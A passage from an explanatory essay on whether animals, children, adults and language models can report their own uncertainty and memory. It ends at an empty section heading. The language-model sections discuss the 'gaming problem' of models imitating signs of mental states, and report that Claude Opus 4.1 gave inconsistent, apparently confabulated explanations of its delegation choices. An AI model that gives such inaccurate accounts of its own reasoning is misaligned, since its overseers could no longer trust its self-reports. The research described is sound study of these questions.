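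The dogs also made poor use of what they found. When they had not seen where the food was hidden but checked before choosing, dogs in the first experiment chose correctly on 68% of trials. Those in the second did so on only 60%, which was not reliably better than guessing. They probably checked mostly by smell, and some may have been too eager for the food to check properly. Belger and Bräuer suggest that foraging dogs may search by default and that knowing where the food is suppresses the search. This accounts for the difference between seen and unseen hiding places, which is the main evidence for second-order thought in the dogs.

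### A hand that wavers

Tests of hesitation require even less training than tests of searching. People who take longer to answer tend to be less confident, though the link is fairly weak. Allritz, McEwen and Call (2021), in *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) show subtle signs of uncertainty*, cite an average correlation of −0.24 across 76 datasets. They wanted to know whether chimpanzees also hesitate more over harder choices.

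Three chimpanzees had learned to touch five pictures on a screen in a fixed order. In the test they sometimes saw only two of the five. A pair is harder when its pictures are close together in the learned order, and when they come late in it. The program accepted either picture first, so the chimpanzees could not learn from the outcome which pairs were difficult. Emma McEwen used video recordings to count how often a chimpanzee's hand paused over a picture or changed direction before the first touch.

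The three chimpanzees wavered on 227 of 690 trials, and each wavered more on harder pairs. In the fitted models, each extra place between the two pictures in the list reduced the expected number of wavering movements by 37% to 61%, depending on the chimpanzee. The chimpanzees seldom chose wrongly, and even the least accurate was right on 79% of the hardest pairs, so wavering revealed differences in difficulty that errors hardly showed. The list was too short to separate the effect of closeness from that of position, since pictures late in the list are also close to each other. But both make a pair harder, so this matters little for the main result.

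A hand can waver because two responses are competing to control it, without the animal thinking about the competition. Allritz and colleagues see the result as indirect evidence that chimpanzees feel uncertain. They think it is too early to say that the chimpanzees also judged that they were uncertain, because the task gave them no way to decline, bet or look for more information.

Other animals have wavered in tasks where they could decline a trial. The dolphin in the 1995 experiment wavered most at the pitches it found ambiguous, often shortly before declining. A macaque called Murph moved his joystick back and forth more on trials he went on to decline. A private sense of difficulty may have caused both the wavering and the declining. But Murph could also have used the movement itself as his cue to decline, and an observer could have used the same cue to decide for him.

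The main problem with hesitation as evidence is that an animal can learn about its own state from its hesitation, much as an observer can, instead of from an inner signal. An animal that relied on hesitation in this way would not be introspecting.

Allritz and colleagues reply that people also use their own movements to judge how difficult a task is, and we call those judgements metacognitive. It seems fair to apply the same standard to animals, as long as "metacognitive" doesn't then imply private access. The distinction between using one's own movements and having private access is also less sharp than it looks. In one experiment, people sometimes felt that they had almost given the wrong answer, and this feeling was more closely related to their response time when the muscles of the wrong hand had been slightly active first. A person may feel such slight activity when an observer would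 need electrodes to detect it.

Experimenters can test whether an animal depends on its visible movements by removing the chance to make them. Hampton did this by having his monkeys choose before any answers appeared. Allritz and colleagues also suggest comparing slow responses with and without wavering, to see whether an animal declines or looks for information more often after one kind than the other.

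### Learning from one's own view

Cecilia Heyes proposed a test in which an animal has to use its own experience to predict what someone else will do. The animal tries on two pairs of goggles of different colours, only one of which it can see through. It then meets someone wearing one of the pairs. The person's behaviour doesn't reveal whether they can see, so the animal has to rely on its own experience of wearing the goggles. The test is mainly about understanding other minds, but an animal might pass it by recognising that someone else is in a state it has been in itself.

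The version for great apes builds on an experiment in *Great apes anticipate that other individuals will act according to false beliefs* (Krupenye, Kano and colleagues, 2016). Apes watched a person look for an object that was no longer where he had last seen it, and they looked towards the place where he wrongly believed it was. Critics replied that the apes might know only the behavioural rule that people search for things where they last saw them.

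In *Great apes use self-experience to anticipate an agent's action*, Kano, Krupenye and colleagues tested this rule with 47 chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans. Each ape first spent about five minutes with a white cloth barrier while an experimenter moved food and other objects behind it. Some apes had a barrier they could see through from close up, and others had an opaque one that looked the same from a distance.

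All the apes then watched the same video. An actor saw an ape-like character called Kong hide an object in one of two boxes, and then went behind a barrier of this kind. Kong moved the object to the other box, took it out again and left with it. The actor came back and reached towards the midpoint between the boxes for six seconds. An eye tracker recorded how long each ape looked at each box. Kano and colleagues subtracted the time spent on the second box from the time spent on the first, and divided the result by the total.

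Apes that had experienced the opaque barrier looked longer at the first box, where the actor would expect the object to be if he had not seen Kong move it. Apes that had experienced the see-through barrier showed no preference, as expected if they thought he had seen Kong take the object away. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.033), but it came from only 30 apes, because the other 17 looked at neither box. The groups did not differ in which box they looked at first. This evidence is encouraging, but one more experiment could easily change the conclusion.

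The original rule about behaviour cannot explain the difference, because both groups saw the actor do exactly the same things. Neither group had ever seen anyone else use such a barrier, so they could not have learned how people behave behind it. Kano and colleagues checked that the groups had paid equal attention to the barrier and to Kong's movements, so one group was probably not more distracted than the other.

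Critics can extend the rule to "people search where they last had an unobstructed line of sight to an object" and suppose that the apes had learned whether this cloth obstructs one. The groups would then have different expectations without attributing any experience to the actor. The extended rule is more complex than the original, since the ape has to learn how the cloth affects its own view and apply this to someone else. But it leaves open whether the ape remembered that it could not see the food, which would be a thought about its own past perception, or only that the cloth blocks the view.

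Kano and colleagues accept another possibility, which Ian Apperly and Stephen Butterfill have developed. An ape might predict where someone will search for an object by keeping track of where that person last encountered it, without representing a belief as such. To test this, researchers would have to check whether apes can predict the actions of someone who is wrong about *what* an object is, not just where it is.

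Barton and Barrett (2025) argue more generally, in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, that behaviour merely consistent with an inner representation cannot rule out other explanations. This is true, but the barrier experiment also tested a particular rival explanation, the original behaviour rule. That rule predicted no difference in the apes' looking times, but the times did differ.

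Similar tests with dogs and chimpanzees suggest that knowing whether you can see through a barrier isn't enough to judge what someone else can see through it. In *Dogs do not use their own experience with novel barriers*, Lonardo, Putnik and colleagues (2024) let dogs learn which of two tunnels contained a transparent screen and which an opaque one. When the dogs wanted to watch the experimenter, 23 of 32 went first to the transparent screen. Yet they followed her gaze towards a bucket just as readily when the opaque screen blocked her view of it. In a second experiment, 60 other dogs could steal food she had forbidden them to take, and they showed no preference for the piece she couldn't see.

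Chimpanzees in an earlier study also ignored the properties of a mask when following someone's gaze, but they preferred to steal food from under a lid that the experimenter could not see through. The dogs may have had less reason to be careful, because they could eat both pieces whichever they took first, and the experimenter never came out from behind her curtain to stop them.

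## Reports in shared signs: trained animals, children and adults

An ape that has been behind an opaque barrier may remember that it could not see the food, or only that the barrier blocks the view. An experimenter could ask a talking child which of these they remember, without first training them on the question, and the child could answer "I couldn't see". Zentall (2025), in *Episodic memory in animals?*, imagines talking to a rat that learned yesterday to press a lever. The rat might say that it is going to press the lever because food will appear, yet not remember ever having pressed it, and an observer could not learn this from the pressing alone.

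Animals can't hold such conversations, but researchers have taught them signs, from a single panel on a screen to a few hundred symbols.

### A panel for "no light"

People with damage to the primary visual cortex, the main entry point for visual signals into the cortex, say they are blind in part of their visual field. Some have blindsight, which means they can still point to a light there, or tell which way it moved, if someone persuades them to guess.

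*Blindsight revisited* (Weiskrantz, 1996) describes a way to record both the guess and the report. A patient, G.Y., had lost the visual cortex on one side in a road accident at age eight. He used two keys to indicate which way a spot had moved, and two "commentary keys" to indicate whether he had any experience of it, however slight. When the spot moved slowly, he reported no experience but was usually right about its direction.

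Cowey and Stoerig (1997), in *Visual detection in monkeys with blindsight*, tried something similar with three monkeys that lacked this area on one side of the brain. *Blindsight in Monkeys, Lost and (perhaps) Found* (Allen-Hermanson, 2010) describes the procedure. A monkey pressed a square in the middle of a touchscreen, a light flashed in one of the four corners, and the monkey earned a reward by touching that corner. On the affected side, the light had to be about 2 to 30 times brighter than on the normal side before the monkeys could detect it. When the light was bright, they almost always touched the correct corner. In another task, some trials had no flash, and the monkey earned its reward on those trials by touching a separate "no light" panel. All three monkeys also touched this panel when a bright light flashed on the affected side.

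The response probably means something simpler than the patient's "I see nothing" that it resembles. The monkeys had learned to touch the panel when the screen was blank, so the touch reports, at most, that there was no light on the screen. G.Y.'s commentary keys are for reporting his own experience, which he knows because someone explained it to him. A monkey with no experience of the light could touch the panel without thinking about its own vision, just as a person who hears nothing may say that the house is quiet.

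Whether the monkeys lacked any experience of the light is also disputed. Kelly and Mole (2006), in *On The Demonstration of Blindsight in Monkeys*, object that the two tasks may differ in what a monkey consciously notices. In the first task it only had to remember to touch whatever flashed. In the second it also had to remember what to do if nothing flashed, and this extra load might have narrowed its attention and made it overlook lights it would otherwise have seen. Allen-Hermanson agrees that the design is flawed but doubts this explanation, because the primary visual cortex is an unlikely place for a problem with working memory. He is puzzled that the monkeys didn't touch the light in the second task, since doing so would still have earned a reward and they had already shown that they could do it. He conjectures that trying and failing to see the light consciously somehow suppresses blindsight.

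Yoshida and Isa (2015), in *Signal detection analysis of blindsight in monkeys*, ran a better-controlled version with two Japanese macaques. The monkeys did two tasks in the same session, with the same targets. In the forced-choice task, a target always appeared in one of two places and the monkey had to look at it. In the yes-no task, a target appeared on only 30% of trials, and the monkey had to keep its eyes still if there was none.

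A monkey that is right on 90% of forced choices has probably detected the target on 80% of trials and guessed correctly on half of the rest. It should therefore look at the target on about 80% of the yes-no trials that have one. Yoshida and Isa made this calculation for bright targets on the affected side and for very faint ones on the normal side:

| Monkey and target | Right when forced to choose | Expected in yes-no task | Found in yes-no task |
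|---|---|---|---|
| T, affected side | 94% | 88% | 51% |
| A, affected side | 92% | 85% | 58% |
| T, faint target, normal side | 83% | 67% | 70% |
| A, faint target, normal side | 91% | 82% | 84% |

The monkeys missed many more targets than expected on the affected side but not on the normal side, so the result was not just a general effect of hard-to-see targets. Yoshida and Isa also varied how often targets appeared to separate the monkeys' sensitivity from their willingness to respond. Sensitivity was still lower in the yes-no task, again only on the affected side.

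This answers several objections about the design, but it is still unclear what the response means. Yoshida and Isa point out that a patient's "no" is an introspective report, while a monkey's is a decision about how to get juice. G.Y. tended to answer "no" when in doubt, while the monkeys tended to answer "yes". His bias disappeared when the experimenters told him to guess when in doubt, which made his task more like the monkeys'.

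Human reports of blindsight need interpretation too. Phillips, in *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision*, argues that the patients have some unusual, degraded conscious vision. If he is right, a patient who says he saw nothing is either wrong about his own experience or using "saw" to mean something clearer than what he experienced. An experimenter can ask the patient which it is, but can't ask the monkey.

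### Asking without warning

Animals that expect a question can prepare for it. A rat that always has to report where it found food may learn which response to make without ever thinking back to the event. Researchers who study episodic memory, the memory of particular past experiences, have therefore looked for a way to surprise animals with a question. Zentall compares this with asking students what they had for dinner last night. Few will have tried to memorise it, so most have to think back to the evening.

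Zentall and his colleagues first taught pigeons to indicate whether they had just pecked. A pigeon had to peck when it saw vertical lines and wait four seconds without pecking when it saw horizontal lines. It then chose between a red light, which earned food if it had just pecked, and a green light, which earned food if it had not.

The pigeons later saw a yellow light that was always followed by food and a blue one that never was, whatever they did. Pigeons tend to peck at a light that comes before food, so they pecked at the yellow one. Then, without warning, the red and green lights came on. The pigeons tended to choose red if they had pecked and green if they had not.

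In another version, the experimenters asked the pigeons whether they had just eaten. Vertical lines normally led to food and horizontal lines did not, and the pigeons answered correctly on over 66% of the surprise trials. When the experimenters reversed these outcomes on some surprise trials, accuracy rose to over 80%. Zentall suggests that the unusual outcome was more memorable. The reversed trials also show that the pigeons were responding to the food itself, because going by the lines would have given the wrong answer.

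In these experiments the question came almost immediately, so a pigeon may have relied on some after-effect of pecking or eating. An experiment with rats makes this less likely. The rats had learned to sniff a series of 4 to 11 odours and then pick the one that came third from last. In a separate task, they searched a maze for food under lids that normally had no smell. Once, the lids did have odours, and the experimenters then unexpectedly offered each rat two of them. Every rat chose the one that had come third from last. When the experimenters repeated the test with a 15-minute delay between the odours and the choice, the results changed little. Zentall takes this as strong evidence that rats can replay a past episode.

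The unexpected question therefore has one of the advantages of conversation, since the animal can't know in advance what it will have to remember. But the animal still has to learn the question beforehand and can give only two answers. The question also becomes less unexpected each time researchers use it.

Moreover, the pigeons and rats report events. Remembering having pecked, or remembering an odour, requires a thought about one's past behaviour or about the odour, but not a thought about remembering. An experimenter could teach an animal one sign for "sure" and another for "unsure", then offer both without warning in an unrelated task. Nate Kornell's monkeys came fairly close to this when they carried their betting icons over from one task to another. But an animal, such as a chimpanzee with a token for "unsure", could pass even this surprise test by responding to its own hesitation.

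### Apes with a vocabulary

From the 1970s, researchers taught several chimpanzees and bonobos to communicate with lexigrams, printed symbols that each stand for a word. These apes could name foods and objects, ask for things and answer simple questions about what they wanted or where something was.

Zentall describes a chimpanzee who volunteered information. She watched someone put food outside the fence of her enclosure. Later, when a caretaker who had not been there arrived, she pointed to the symbol for the food and then towards its location. The caretaker could not have prompted her, so she evidently remembered what the food was and where it was. But Zentall cites an objection by Bennett Schwartz and colleagues that she may simply have updated her knowledge of what was where, without needing to think back to the moment when she saw the food.

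Michael Beran and his colleagues used naming to test whether chimpanzees know what they have seen. Three language-trained chimpanzees could get a hidden food by naming it with the right symbol. They usually named it at once if they had seen what it was, and usually looked in the container first if they had not. Because they had to name the food rather than reach for a tube, this is harder to explain as a habit of grabbing at food. But a chimpanzee that has seen a banana has a name ready, so it could search whenever no name comes to mind, without thinking that it doesn't know.

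It would be much more informative if a chimpanzee used a symbol for "forgot" in a new situation and then answered a question about what it had forgotten. Nothing so clear is on record. Symbol-trained apes mostly make requests, usually for food or an activity. They comment on things less often, and least often on what they know or remember. This is only weak evidence that they lack such thoughts, because their symbols were mostly for foods, objects, people, places and activities. An ape without a symbol for "unsure" can't easily report being unsure. The few apparent exceptions are hard to assess, because a caretaker who knows an ape well may read too much into a short string of symbols.

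The most famous of these apes, a bonobo called Kanzi, also understood a good deal of spoken English. Amalia Bastos and Christopher Krupenye used this in an experiment on pretence, published in 2026. An experimenter pretended to pour juice from an empty jug into two empty cups, then pretended to empty one of them, and asked Kanzi where the juice was. He pointed to the cup that still held the imaginary juice about two-thirds of the time. When he could choose between a cup of real juice and a cup of pretend juice, he usually took the real one, which suggests he didn't believe the pretend juice was real. He also kept track of an imaginary grape.

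Kanzi could apparently follow where an imaginary object was while knowing that it was not really there. This goes beyond responding to what is in front of him, and researchers could ask him about it because he understood English. But his answers were about juice and grapes, not about his own imagining. Some psychologists have argued that understanding pretence involves representing a mental state, because one has to grasp that someone is pretending that a cup is full. Others think it is enough to imagine a full cup and keep this separate from one's beliefs about the real one. Two-year-old children can follow such games long before they pass the usual tests of false belief. Kanzi's answers fit both accounts, so they don't show that he could think about his own imagining. They also come from a single ape with a very unusual upbringing.

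### Children before and after they have the words

Children come to share a language with the experimenter, so researchers can compare what they do before and after they can talk about their minds. Proust describes an experiment by Louise Goupil and Sid Kouider with infants of 12 and 18 months. An infant watched someone hide a toy in one of two boxes, waited while a curtain hid the boxes, and then pointed to one. The toy was out of reach in a pocket inside the box. Infants searched longer when they had pointed to the right box, though this depended on how long they had waited.

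Proust takes this as evidence against an explanation based on memory strength, which she says predicts that search time will vary only with the delay. That inference seems hasty, because even after the same delay, a memory can be stronger on one trial than on another, and it will usually be stronger when the infant is right. An infant that searched longer when its memory was stronger would therefore also search longer after correct choices.

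In another of Goupil's experiments, 20-month-old infants could look to a parent for help in finding the toy. They did so mainly when the choice was difficult, and made fewer errors than infants who had no way to ask. Looking to a parent is a kind of report, because parents already understand the signal. The infants could not yet have said that they had forgotten, so the result shows that children can communicate something about their uncertainty before they can describe it in words. It does not show whether they represent the uncertainty as a state of mind, because asking for help whenever a choice is difficult has the same result as an animal's opting out.

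Slightly older children can follow spoken instructions, which tell them what an opt-out response means. In *Uncertainty Monitoring by Young Children in a Computerized Task*, Beran, Decker and colleagues (2012) had 17 children, averaging about four and a half years old, give blue presents to one cartoon mouse and pink presents to another. The presents came in 20 shades. If the children didn't know whether a present was blue or pink, they could give it to a helper, who passed it on to the right mouse. They earned a sticker for every five presents, regardless of their answers.

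The children asked for help most often with shades near the middle of the range, where they made the most errors. Across the 20 shades, the correlation between accuracy and requests for help was −0.49. Fifteen of the children used the helper on at least a tenth of their trials, but over a fairly broad range of shades and less efficiently than adults and monkeys in similar tasks.

The experimenter had told these children that the helper was for when they didn't know, whereas a monkey has to work out the meaning of the response from rewards. But a child could still have followed a simpler rule, such as "purple ones go to the helper". The experimenters could have asked a few of the children why they had called the helper.

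Asking doesn't always help with children this young. In an experiment that Proust describes, three-and-a-half-year-olds learned which object went with which animal, tried to pick the right object out of four, and then rated their confidence on a row of five smiley faces. Their ratings were no higher for pairs they remembered than for pairs they didn't, but they looked longer at the most confident faces when they had been right. They evidently had some information about how well they had done that their ratings didn't reflect.

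Two other findings suggest that children have to learn to make these reports. Kristen Lyons and Simona Ghetti taught children aged 3 to 5 which words went with feeling unsure, and found that the children's verbal confidence ratings then matched their opt-out choices. Stéphane Bernard and colleagues found that three-year-olds without such training skipped trials sensibly, but how well they did this was unrelated to how well they understood false beliefs. These results fit Proust's view that the early skill needs no concept of a mental state. They mainly concern how children show what they can monitor, though learning the words may also give children a new way to think about it.

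Evidence from Nicaragua bears more directly on *having* the concepts. Deaf children there began to create a sign language when new schools brought them together in the late 1970s. The first group grew up with an early form of the language that had few signs for mental states, and younger signers developed it further. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas tested adult and adolescent signers twice over two years. They recorded how often people used signs for states such as thinking and knowing, and gave them a false-belief test that used pictures and very little language.

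At first the older signers used few signs for mental states and did poorly on the test, although they were adults with many years of social experience. Over the two years some began to use more of these signs, and their understanding of false belief also improved. The test hardly depended on language, so they probably hadn't just become better at expressing something they already understood.

This is better evidence than the studies of adults who repeat words to block their inner speech, because those adults had already learned a language. It supports the proposal that people learn to think explicitly about minds partly from one another. But the groups were small, and signers who learned new signs had also talked more about what people think, so the signs themselves may not have made the difference. The test was also about someone else's false belief, so it doesn't show whether the older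 signers had previously been unable to notice their own uncertainty. An opt-out test could have shown whether they monitored that uncertainty normally, as Shea and colleagues' account predicts.

### Adults who explain choices they did not make

Fluent adults can answer any question about their own minds, but their answers may be wrong. In a review published in 1977, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row and picked the best. From left to right, 12%, 17%, 31% and 40% of people chose each pair, so position evidently mattered. Nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters asked whether it might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

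The shoppers seem to have given the usual kind of reason for choosing stockings, which an observer could have suggested equally well, but they were not lying. Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere-sounding account of one's own mind that does not depend on the state it describes. Nisbett and Wilson found more generally that people explaining the causes of their behaviour often did no better than outsiders who guessed.

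People in the stocking experiment knew what they had chosen but misjudged why. People can also fail to notice when they are given something other than what they chose, which is called choice blindness. In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed no more than about a quarter of these swaps. On the others they readily explained a choice they had not made, sometimes by pointing to a feature, such as earrings, that the face they had actually chosen didn't have.

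A shared language makes such an explanation easy to understand without making it accurate. The man with the photograph is clearly talking about his own preference, while it is unclear whether a monkey that declines a test is reporting on its own mind. But the man's explanation depends on the photograph in his hand, so it is poor evidence about how he chose.

These experiments concern people's explanations, given afterward, of what caused a choice, so they don't show that all self-reports are unreliable. "I am unsure" or "I can't remember the title" describes a current state, and Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know a good deal about what they are currently feeling and attending to. Researchers can also check such reports. If people are more often right when they say they are sure, their confidence carries some information, though this doesn't show where the information came from.

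Careful questioning may also make people's reports more accurate. In 2013, Claire Petitmengin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the photographs, but for some choices an interviewer guided people through a careful description of how they had chosen. After these interviews, people detected the swap in 80% of cases. The researchers concluded that people can gain access to their decisions if someone helps them attend in the right way. But the interview may simply have helped people remember which face they had chosen, because they had just described the choice in detail.

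## Testing machines by what they choose and what they say

In the photograph experiment, some people explained why they had picked a photograph they had actually rejected. They had at least learned words like "prefer" and "unsure" partly by applying them to themselves, whereas a language model learned them from text. Its developer first trains it to predict the next word in a very large collection of human writing, including diaries, novels and psychology papers, and then trains it further to hold useful conversations. A model that predicts human writing well will write "I'm not sure" where a person would.

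A monkey can't tell us that it has forgotten something, whereas a language model would probably produce a fluent report of forgetting whether or not it had any information about its own state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which plants concepts in models' internal states and tests what they detect, starts from the same difficulty, that models can imitate the many demonstrations of introspection in their training data.

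### The gaming problem

A language model can show the signs of a mental state without having it. Jonathan Birch and Kristin Andrews, philosophers who work on animal minds, called this the gaming problem in 2023. Researchers who want to know whether a crab feels pain look for behaviours such as tending a wound or giving up something valuable to avoid a shock. These are useful evidence because a crab can't have learned them from written descriptions of pain. A language model can learn to imitate them from its training data, which include the list of behaviours, the studies that use it and countless descriptions of people in pain. It can do this without intending to deceive anyone, since its training rewards it for writing as people do. Birch and Andrews were concerned with feelings, but the same argument applies to statements like "I don't remember".

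One response is to control what a system learns from. In 2017 Susan Schneider, a philosopher, and Edwin Turner, an astrophysicist, proposed that developers keep an AI system away from information about consciousness while they build it, and then question it. If the system came up with the idea of a mind leaving its body, for example, it could not have copied it. A version for second-order thought would remove all talk of remembering, doubting and being sure from the training data. Researchers would then see whether the system found its own way to say that it was unsure.

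Removing all talk about thinking from a model's training text would be very hard. Current models need huge amounts of text, and people rarely write for long without mentioning what somebody thinks. A filter that deleted every passage containing "believe", "forget" or "guess" would delete most fiction, and would still leave sentences like "she went back to check the lock", from which a model could learn a good deal about doubt. A model trained on the remaining text would probably be less capable, and like an ape that has no symbol for "unsure", it would lack the words to report its own thoughts. Its failure to mention them would therefore prove little.

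The researchers could teach the model the missing words afterwards, but they would have to show it when to use them, and it might learn nothing more. In 2023 Ethan Perez and Robert Long suggested a way to make self-reports more informative without a purified training set. Researchers would train a model to answer questions about itself that they can check, then test it on other kinds of checkable questions about itself. If it answered those correctly too, they would have some reason to trust its answers to questions they can't check, though nobody could confirm that the skill had carried over to them.

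### Leaving a question to a teammate

Researchers can also ignore what models say about themselves and look at what they choose, as experimenters have had to do with animals. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, designed two games for this purpose. He tested models released between early 2024 and August 2025:

- from Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4, Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 3 and Haiku 3
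- from OpenAI, GPT-5 (without its reasoning mode), GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini
- from Google, Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.5 Flash Lite, 2.0 Flash and 1.5 Pro
- from other companies, Grok 3, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 3.

Each model first took a baseline test of difficult science questions and obscure factual ones. Ackerman made four sets by using both kinds in a multiple-choice and a short-answer format. In the multiple-choice format, the models' average scores ranged from 30% to 75%, so each model could answer many of the questions but not many others.

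In the Delegate Game, a model and a teammate try to get as many right answers as possible between them. Ackerman constructed a record of an earlier round to show the model how often the teammate is right. After seeing it, the model receives questions one at a time and either answers each one or passes it to the teammate. Passing is equivalent to the monkey's decline response. The model gains nothing by describing its confidence, so it can't succeed just by imitating how people talk about theirs.

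A model that could tell which questions it would get wrong would delegate those. But it might also delegate questions that look hard, which an observer could identify too. Ackerman therefore calculated partial correlations, which measure how closely two things are related after controlling for other variables. These variables included the question's subject, length, answer type, difficulty as rated by humans, and proportion of characters that were not letters. For some models, he also asked the model to estimate what share of college-educated people would know the answer, and controlled for that estimate.

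With these controls, many models still tended to answer questions they had got right at baseline and delegate those they had got wrong, but the effect was weak. The highest partial correlation for any model on any set was 0.3, so baseline correctness explained at most about 9% of the variation that the other variables did not. Few models showed the effect on all four sets, though newer ones generally did better.

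The probabilities that a language model assigns to its possible answers are a better measure of its confidence than correctness, because a model can be confident and wrong. Entropy measures how evenly those probabilities are spread. It is about 0.24 bits if the model gives one of four options 97% and the others 1% each, and 2 bits if it gives each option 25%. Most of the models that return these probabilities were more likely to delegate questions on which their baseline entropy had been high, and for the best of them the partial correlation was nearly 0.5.

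A model cannot read these probabilities while deciding, because the network computes them in its last step. Ackerman suggests that an earlier signal may influence both the probabilities and the decision to delegate. If so, the models may resemble the simple subject in the dot task, whose choices would also correlate with its uncertainty even though it read only its percept. Response competition is a less likely explanation, because models also succeeded in a version where they only indicated whether they would answer or delegate.

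Visible difficulty is harder to rule out. Ackerman controlled for features that a person could name, but a model may have learned from its training data that language models tend to get certain kinds of facts wrong. The models did rely on such cues, often badly. Several delegated factual questions more often when they asked for a number, although they had done better than average on those questions. Such cues, including the models' estimates of what other people would know, often predicted delegation at least as well as the models' own uncertainty did. Ackerman accepts that some cues may have escaped his controls.

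The models also made poor use of whatever information they had about themselves. A good player should help the team score higher than either member could alone, but only Sonnet 3.5 did this on any question set, by 5.4 percentage points on the multiple-choice science questions and 8.6 on the short-answer factual ones. OpenAI's models nearly always delegated too little. Ackerman suspects that their training gave them a tendency to answer, so they may have had more information than their choices revealed, as some capuchins and jays may have had. Opus 4.1 often explained its choices without being asked, and its explanations were often inconsistent with each other, which suggests they were confabulations.

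### Giving a different answer

Knowing whether you can answer a question is different from knowing what you will say. In the Second Chance Game, a model saw a question from the baseline test and a message saying its previous answer was wrong, whether or not it was. The model had to give a different answer without seeing the previous one. A person could do this by noticing which answer came to mind and avoiding it.

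Models sometimes change their answers for no good reason. Ackerman therefore compared the results with those from a neutral version, in which the model was told that its previous response had been lost and that it should choose again. Suppose a model changes 20% of its answers after the neutral message and 60% after being told they were wrong. That is a gain of 40 percentage points, half the 80 that a perfect player would gain. The best models did about this well.

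There are ways to change more answers without anticipating them. A model could choose at random, choose implausible options or simply become more erratic. Ackerman checked for each of these in the models that return probabilities:

- A model that chose at random would do no better than chance on the questions it had got wrong at baseline.
- A model that chose implausible options would not favour the option it had ranked second at baseline.
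- A model that became more erratic would have higher entropy during the game.

Only GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini changed their answers more often and passed all three checks on both multiple-choice sets.

These checks don't rule out a simpler explanation. Someone who has answered a question wrongly has probably given the most tempting answer, so the next most plausible one is a better guess. A model that reasoned this way would switch from its first choice to its second while thinking only about the question. An experimenter could test this by telling the model that *another* model's answer had been wrong, or by choosing questions on which its own first choice was unusual. It is also puzzling that all the models changed their answers more often when they had been unsure at baseline, since someone who can foresee her own answer should find it easiest to avoid when she is sure of it.

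### Predicting oneself

If a model has private information about itself, it should be able to predict its own behaviour better than another model can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested this by asking models about responses they had not yet given. For instance, a model might be shown the words "Near the summits of Mount" and asked for the second character of its response. If it would have continued with "Fuji", the right answer is "u". In other tests, the model had to predict whether it would give an even number, or whether it would choose an option that favoured wealth. It had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers compared its prediction with its actual response to the original prompt.

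Without special training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a narrower set of examples. They trained each model on 30,000 questions about its own behaviour, with the correct answers, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. If the first model relied only on the examples, the second should have predicted the first's behaviour about as well as the first did. The researchers then tested both on datasets neither had trained on.

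| Model whose behaviour they predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so the difference can't be due to one being more capable in general. GPT-4 also had an advantage in predicting itself, while GPT-3.5's was less than one percentage point. GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35%, even when it was given more examples of Llama's behaviour.

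Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on a thousand responses from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old 21.7%. If it had only memorised facts about itself, it should have kept predicting the old behaviour.

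However, the skill was narrow. Models could not predict the main character of a story they would write or the length of their responses. They also had no special insight into whether they would change an answer when someone asked "Are you sure?". Llama predicted its own reaction to this question with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's with 76.5%.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeed by simulating themselves. In their account, the network computes how it would continue the sentence about the mountain, then picks out the second letter. This would explain why models failed on longer responses, which they could hardly compute in a single step. It would also give a model an advantage over other models in predicting its own responses, because no other model continues sentences in quite the same way.

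But self-simulation might involve thinking only about the mountain. The philosopher Gareth Evans pointed out that if someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world rather than look inward for a belief. Similarly, a model could have a way to reach a fact about itself that others lack, without representing it as a fact about itself. So even a clear advantage in self-prediction would show privileged access but not second-order thought in the demanding sense.

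### A rival that is nearly identical

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, question whether such an advantage shows even privileged access. A model is more like itself than like any other model, and this likeness alone may explain why its answers about itself fit its own behaviour best. Song and her co-authors therefore asked whether a model could predict itself better than it predicted a nearly identical model.

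They studied 21 open models from the OLMo 2, Qwen 2.5, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with between 1.5 and 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Each model saw pairs of sentences that differed slightly, so that one was grammatical and the other wasn't. The researchers measured its preference directly from the probabilities it assigned to the two sentences:

preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2).

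They also asked the model, in various ways, which sentence was better English. If a model uses its own probabilities to answer such questions, its answers should match those probabilities better than they match another model's. This should be true even if the other model is almost the same, such as one trained the same way from a different random starting point.

The models were good at recognising grammatical sentences by either method, but their answers were only weakly related to their own probabilities, with correlations no higher than 0.25. A model's answers matched the probabilities of similar models somewhat better than those of dissimilar ones, but they matched its own no better than similarity alone would predict. A second experiment, in which models chose between two possible next words, gave the same result. It included random word sequences, for which there was no right answer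 that could make different models agree.

Controlling for similarity improves the test, but it also makes introspection harder to detect. If two models assign nearly the same probabilities, a model that could read its own perfectly would give reports that match the other model's probabilities almost as well. An advantage would be easier to detect in pairs that differ more, though the researchers found none there either. The result also concerns only one kind of state. A person judging a sentence may think about the rules of English rather than how likely she would be to say it, and a model may do something similar.

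Differences in training may explain most of the conflict with Binder's results. Song and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning, and Binder's models could do very little without it either. Fine-tuning may let a model use information it already has about itself, though a comparison with a fine-tuned near twin would be better evidence of this.

### How private the information has to be

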